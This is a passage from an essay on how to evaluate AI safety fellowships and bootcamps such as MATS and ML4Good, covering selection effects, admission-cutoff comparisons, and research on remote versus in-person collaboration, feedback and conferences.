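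The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, to publish within days an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and tries to estimate results for alumni who didn't answer. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will aim for one with its next cohort.

### Who would have got there anyway?

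The auditor suspected that MATS might be measuring a selection effect, because 30% of its alumni say they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would probably have looked for another way into alignment research if MATS had rejected them.

MATS also asks alumni what difference it made. In a survey with a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS reported these two answers together, although they mean very different things. Some individual testimony is more convincing. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, says that it would not exist without MATS, and he is well placed to know how it began. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organisation, thinks something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later.

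A programme that gets someone a job adds little to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed full-time a year earlier. With so many candidates, a programme may mostly affect which of them gets a junior research job. That can still be valuable if remote training lets an employer find a much better candidate in Bangalore than the ones it knows in Berkeley. A placement rate doesn't show whether this happened.

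### Why jobs are a poor measure of learning

Placement rates are an even worse measure of what people learned. Employers may treat a place on a competitive programme as a sign of ability, much as they treat a degree from a famous university. A programme that taught nothing could therefore still help its alumni get hired and save employers time. Someone could also learn a great deal from a remote mentor but stay in their old job because they can't move to London.

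A better test would be to give participants and similar non-participants the same research task, such as finding the flaw in an experiment or choosing the most promising of several projects whose results are known but unpublished. Experts could then mark the answers without knowing who had taken part. The head of MATS suggested something similar, with a panel of experts assessing the research that fellows produce by the end of the programme. That would be much better evidence than participants' ratings of their own research taste.

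Counting contacts can also leave out what people learned. One organiser surveyed about 500 people three to eight months after they had attended effective altruism events, and asked specifically how new connections had been valuable. When the organiser grouped similar answers, more people had mentioned something they learned than connections. The result depends on the grouping, but it is a reason not to judge virtual events by connections alone.

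### Just above and just below the cut-off

As a remedy, the auditor proposes comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed out. Suppose a programme scores its applicants and admits everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally able and motivated, so if those just above it do much better afterwards, the programme is the most likely reason. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator.

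Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff works only if selectors can't rank people precisely near it, and they probably can't. A senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers differed by only 0.05 points out of ten on average, but individual ratings changed a lot, and those changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who turned out strongest were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

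In an example with invented numbers, a programme receives 300 applications, scores them out of 100 and admits the 30 people who score at least 80. Eighteen months later, 18 of the 30 (60%) work in AI safety, compared with 27 of the 270 rejected applicants (10%). The programme appears to have raised people's chances by 50 percentage points.

Of the ten applicants who scored just above the line (80 to 82) and got in, five work in AI safety. Of the ten who scored just below it (77 to 79) and didn't, four do. This difference is 10 percentage points, so most of the original gap probably came from selection. But if one more of the rejected ten worked in AI safety, the difference would vanish. The next table shows roughly how uncertain the estimate is for larger groups with the same shares, 50% and 40%.

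| People on each side of the line | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | −33 to +53 points |
| 100 | 10 points | −4 to +24 points |
| 400 | 10 points | +3 to +17 points |

With ten people on each side of the cut-off, the results are compatible with a programme that does a lot of harm or a lot of good. Even 100 on each side can't rule out no effect. That takes about 400 on each side, more than any single programme could supply from one round. If all 17 programmes in the audit contributed ten people from each side of their cut-offs, they would reach 400 after two or three rounds. The full version of the method needs still more people, because it also fits a trend to the scores on each side to allow for the small difference in ability between the two groups.

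Pooling would average results from very different programmes. A 30-hour online course and ten weeks in Berkeley could have very different effects, which a pooled figure would hide. It would make sense to pool online and in-person programmes separately, even if that meant waiting a few more rounds.

The auditor would first count the applicants who are working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, then those who have published. Most of this information is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the auditor would not need a survey. Applicants did not provide their details for research, so programmes would need either their consent or a documented legal justification, and would have to keep individuals anonymous. The auditor would also require programmes to publish their definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a programme could analyse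 the data privately and release the results only if they were favourable.

The same method could measure what people gain from going to a hub. Everyone in Nanda's online training for MATS had the same remote phase before he picked some of them for Berkeley, so comparing those he only just accepted with those he only just turned down would help isolate the effect of the Berkeley phase. One round has far too few people for this comparison, but MATS could combine several.

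### Speed, mentors and private evaluations

The head of MATS objected to experiments on admissions for several reasons. Advanced AI may be only a few years away, so admitting slightly weaker fellows for even one round could do harm, mainly by wasting the best mentors' time. These mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and they would not want to work with people picked at random. The most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

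These are good reasons not to hold a lottery for places, which someone else had suggested, but they are weak objections to the cut-off design. As the auditor pointed out, that design uses decisions programmes have already made, so no mentor has to accept anyone they didn't choose. Many alumni also finished long enough ago for their results to be visible.

The mentors' role creates a technical problem because, if each mentor picks fellows by personal judgement, MATS may have no single score with a cutoff for admission. Another commenter had seen members of a hiring panel give the same score for different reasons. In such cases, evaluators could still compare the people each mentor accepted with those the mentor shortlisted but did not accept, but they would be less sure that the two groups were alike.

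Someone who has worked with ML4Good raised a different concern, that the cut-off design doesn't measure the effect on the strongest participants. They said the bootcamps are mostly for the best three people in each cohort, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. The auditor replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help, but neither had data. A programme could still have a large effect by speeding up a brilliant person's career by a year, so it would be worth measuring how long people took to find their first role as well as whether they found one.

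Someone who narrowly misses MATS may also join SPAR or another fellowship, and if they do well there, MATS will look less effective when accepted and rejected applicants are compared. That is the right comparison for a donor deciding whether MATS needs more places, but it underestimates the value of having training programmes at all.

A first version of the study would cost little, because it needs only old application scores and some searching, much of which AI can now do. That weakens the objection of one critic of the audit, who thought that programmes at this stage obviously work and should spend the money on improving their product.

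The head of MATS also said that the funder Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never published them. These might be better than anything an outside evaluator could produce, because few evaluators have the expertise to judge alignment research. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the funder's staff cites its larger surveys and many conversations as evidence that past programmes had large and predictable effects. Surveys and conversations alone cannot separate those effects from selection. If the unpublished investigations can, publishing them would settle much of the argument, but for now other donors and applicants have to rely on the funder's own account.

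### Ideas on a video call

Researchers outside alignment have studied the effects of distance more carefully, but they mostly compare colleagues who meet online with colleagues who share a room. A newcomer far from any hub often has to choose between a video call and no contact. These studies can help estimate what that person loses by not being in the room, but not what they gain from the call.

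In a randomised experiment published in 2022, Melanie Brucks of Columbia Business School and Jonathan Levav of Stanford assigned 602 people, in pairs, to work in person or by video and asked them for creative uses for a product. The in-person pairs came up with 15 to 20% more ideas, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. People on video spent more time looking at their partner and less around the room, and those who looked around more had more ideas.

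Brucks and Levav repeated the comparison with nearly 1,500 telecommunications engineers in five countries, who suggested ideas for real products. Again, pairs in the same room had more ideas. But Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity* reports that both groups of engineers chose equally good ideas, and that in the laboratory the pairs on video were better at choosing.

This probably also applies when two alignment researchers list possible explanations for an odd result. The loss is modest, though. If ideas come at a steady rate, a pair on video can make up for it by talking for about 70 minutes instead of an hour. The finding about choosing ideas is encouraging for remote mentorship, where much of the mentor's job is to pick out a newcomer's best ideas. However, choosing from a list that two people have just written is much easier than judging whether a research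 problem will still look worthwhile in six months.

According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, Brucks doesn't expect the effect to fade as people get used to the software, because it appeared among engineers at work as well as in the laboratory. That is reasonable, but she didn't follow the same people over time. She also suggests turning cameras off while thinking of ideas, which her students liked.

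### Feedback from the next desk

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) comes closest to measuring how newcomers learn technical craft. The study covers software engineers at a large online retailer, where colleagues had to review and comment on each piece of code before it went live. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone was equally far apart, so if engineers had been getting extra feedback because they sat together, that advantage should have disappeared.

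Before the offices closed, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments than those on split teams, or roughly ten comments per piece of code instead of eight. The closure removed most of this advantage (18.3 percentage points), and the lost comments were disproportionately the helpful ones. When the firm later told people to return to the office, engineers who got their teammates back improved their code more than those whose teammates were still elsewhere. They became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, at a firm where 3.5% of changes contained one. Newer and younger engineers gained about twice as much as the average.

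Reviewers wrote all of these comments online, so they could have made them from anywhere. People who sat together asked more follow-up questions and approached a wider range of colleagues. This supports the idea that an office helps mainly by making small questions easy to ask. A remote programme could recover some of the loss by making a mentor available for half an hour each day for anything, however minor. Split teams still received about four fifths as much feedback as the others.

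The findings probably apply well to people writing code for alignment experiments, but the engineers were colleagues with a duty to review one another's work. A volunteer mentor can leave a message unanswered, so a remote newcomer may lose much more than a fifth. The data also end in mid-2024, and researchers now use AI to check a lot of their code. That should make them less dependent on the people sitting nearby for small technical questions, though it doesn't replace a colleague who knows why the experiment matters.

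Sitting near teammates also reduced how much code experienced engineers wrote, because they spent time helping them. Alignment is short of experienced mentors, so an office full of newcomers might reduce the field's research output. With video calls, mentors can limit the interruptions, although newcomers then learn less.

Emanuel and colleagues found that when a team hired even one person who worked elsewhere, its meetings moved online and feedback dropped sharply, even among teammates who still sat together. So a laboratory in Berkeley has reason to hesitate before adding one remote researcher to an office team. An all-remote team avoids this particular problem. Similarly, separate virtual conferences seem to work better than virtual tickets to an in-person one.

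### Fewer ties between groups

Most remote newcomers need contact with people outside their immediate group, and a study of Microsoft employees suggests that remote work weakens this kind of contact most. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues) compared employees who were sent home in March 2020 with employees who already worked from home. The pandemic affected both groups, but only the first changed where it worked. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's should therefore leave the effect of remote work, provided that the pandemic affected both groups in the same way.

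Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter. Employees also added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. For many of these effects, about half came from colleagues working remotely rather than from the employee doing so, so an employee who returned to the office while colleagues stayed remote would not have fully reversed them.

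Alignment organisations that go remote would probably lose contact with one another in the same way, and their staff would hear less about work elsewhere. But the 25% fall was among employees who already had contacts across the company to lose. A person in Bangalore who joins an open Discord server or a reading group with outside speakers is adding contacts, so we can't use that figure to judge what online communities do for them.

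### Do distant teams make fewer breakthroughs?

Lin, Frey and Wu analysed 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), which Nature published in 2023. They called a paper disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing its references, as if it had replaced them. For each paper, they counted the later papers that cite only it (A), both it and its references (B), or only its references (C). The score is (A − B) / (A + B + C), and a score above zero counts as disruptive. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while a 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

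The share of disruptive papers fell from 28% when all the authors were in one city to 22% when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. But distant teams also differ from local ones in size, field and experience. After the researchers allowed for such differences and compared papers by the same authors, the figures were 20.4% and 19.5%. The remaining gap is statistically solid because the sample is very large, but it is too small to matter much to anyone deciding whether to work with someone in another country.

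Their findings about who does what are more relevant to newcomers. In a smaller set of papers whose authors stated their contributions, the same scientists helped to conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams and 51% in remote ones, but were about as likely to perform experiments in either. When two remote authors had similar numbers of citations, they conceived the research together in 33% of cases. This fell to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In local teams, the rate stayed at about 34% whatever the gap.

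SPAR and AI Safety Camp divide the work in much the same way. But distance may not be the cause. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a junior author in the same city is often the senior author's own student, who can expect to be included in planning. A mentor could avoid much of this problem by asking a remote newcomer to help choose the research question.

In an earlier working paper, *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They compared teams with exactly the same members before and after one of them moved to another institution. They used a stricter threshold for disruptive research, counting only the top tenth of scores. On average, separation reduced a team's chance of producing such research by 0.6 percentage points, from about 10%. But the reduction was statistically significant only before 2010, and after 2015 separated teams did slightly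 better. The negative effect was also smaller in countries with more broadband, which fits the explanation that tools such as Slack, Zoom and shared documents helped separated teams work together.

The two papers disagree about whether the penalty has disappeared. Lin and colleagues found that it persisted when they allowed for changes over time, but they defined remote teams by city instead of institution and did not restrict the comparison to unchanged teams. The other paper's design better isolates the effect of distance, but the teams it follows had already worked together in one place. It therefore shows that established collaborators can now separate without much harm, but not that strangers can start a collaboration online. Both papers suggest that any average effect is small.

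In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million preprints and found that collaboration between institutions rose after 2021, while the number of citations papers received in their first year fell. They suggest that scientists were missing spontaneous conversations in person. The fall in citations is weak evidence against remote work, because the study compares science before and after a pandemic that disrupted research in many other ways, and it had no comparison group of scientists who carried on as before. Lin and colleagues also found that distant teams' papers received more citations than local teams' papers.

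### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

In late August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice, according to The Iceberg's *Lost in the Storm*. Unlike AI safety programmes, economists then had a large group of people who had planned to take part but couldn't, for reasons unrelated to their ability.

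*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used data on 17,467 academics to compare outcomes for people due to attend a cancelled conference with the usual pattern at conferences that went ahead. The cancellation made people 16% less likely to write an article with someone else due to attend. Times Higher Education's article, also titled *Lost in the storm*, reports that 548 papers were published, 76 fewer than the expected 624. Academics who worked on closely related topics at distant institutions lost the most.

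Alignment researchers probably benefit from conferences in a similar way. Conferences help people working on the same problem in different countries discover each other, as happened to Kyungeun Lim in London, and they have few other chances to do so. The size of the effect may differ, because the political scientists belonged to an established profession with many other meetings, whereas a newcomer to alignment may attend one event a year and know nobody beforehand.

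The study can't show whether an online conference would have saved those 76 papers, because the alternative in 2012 was no conference. But Campos and colleagues did find that papers by people who had attended the same conference did better than others, and that the advantage was greatest for new teams and for teams whose members worked in different places. This suggests that a programme that can afford only a few plane tickets should give them to people in such teams.
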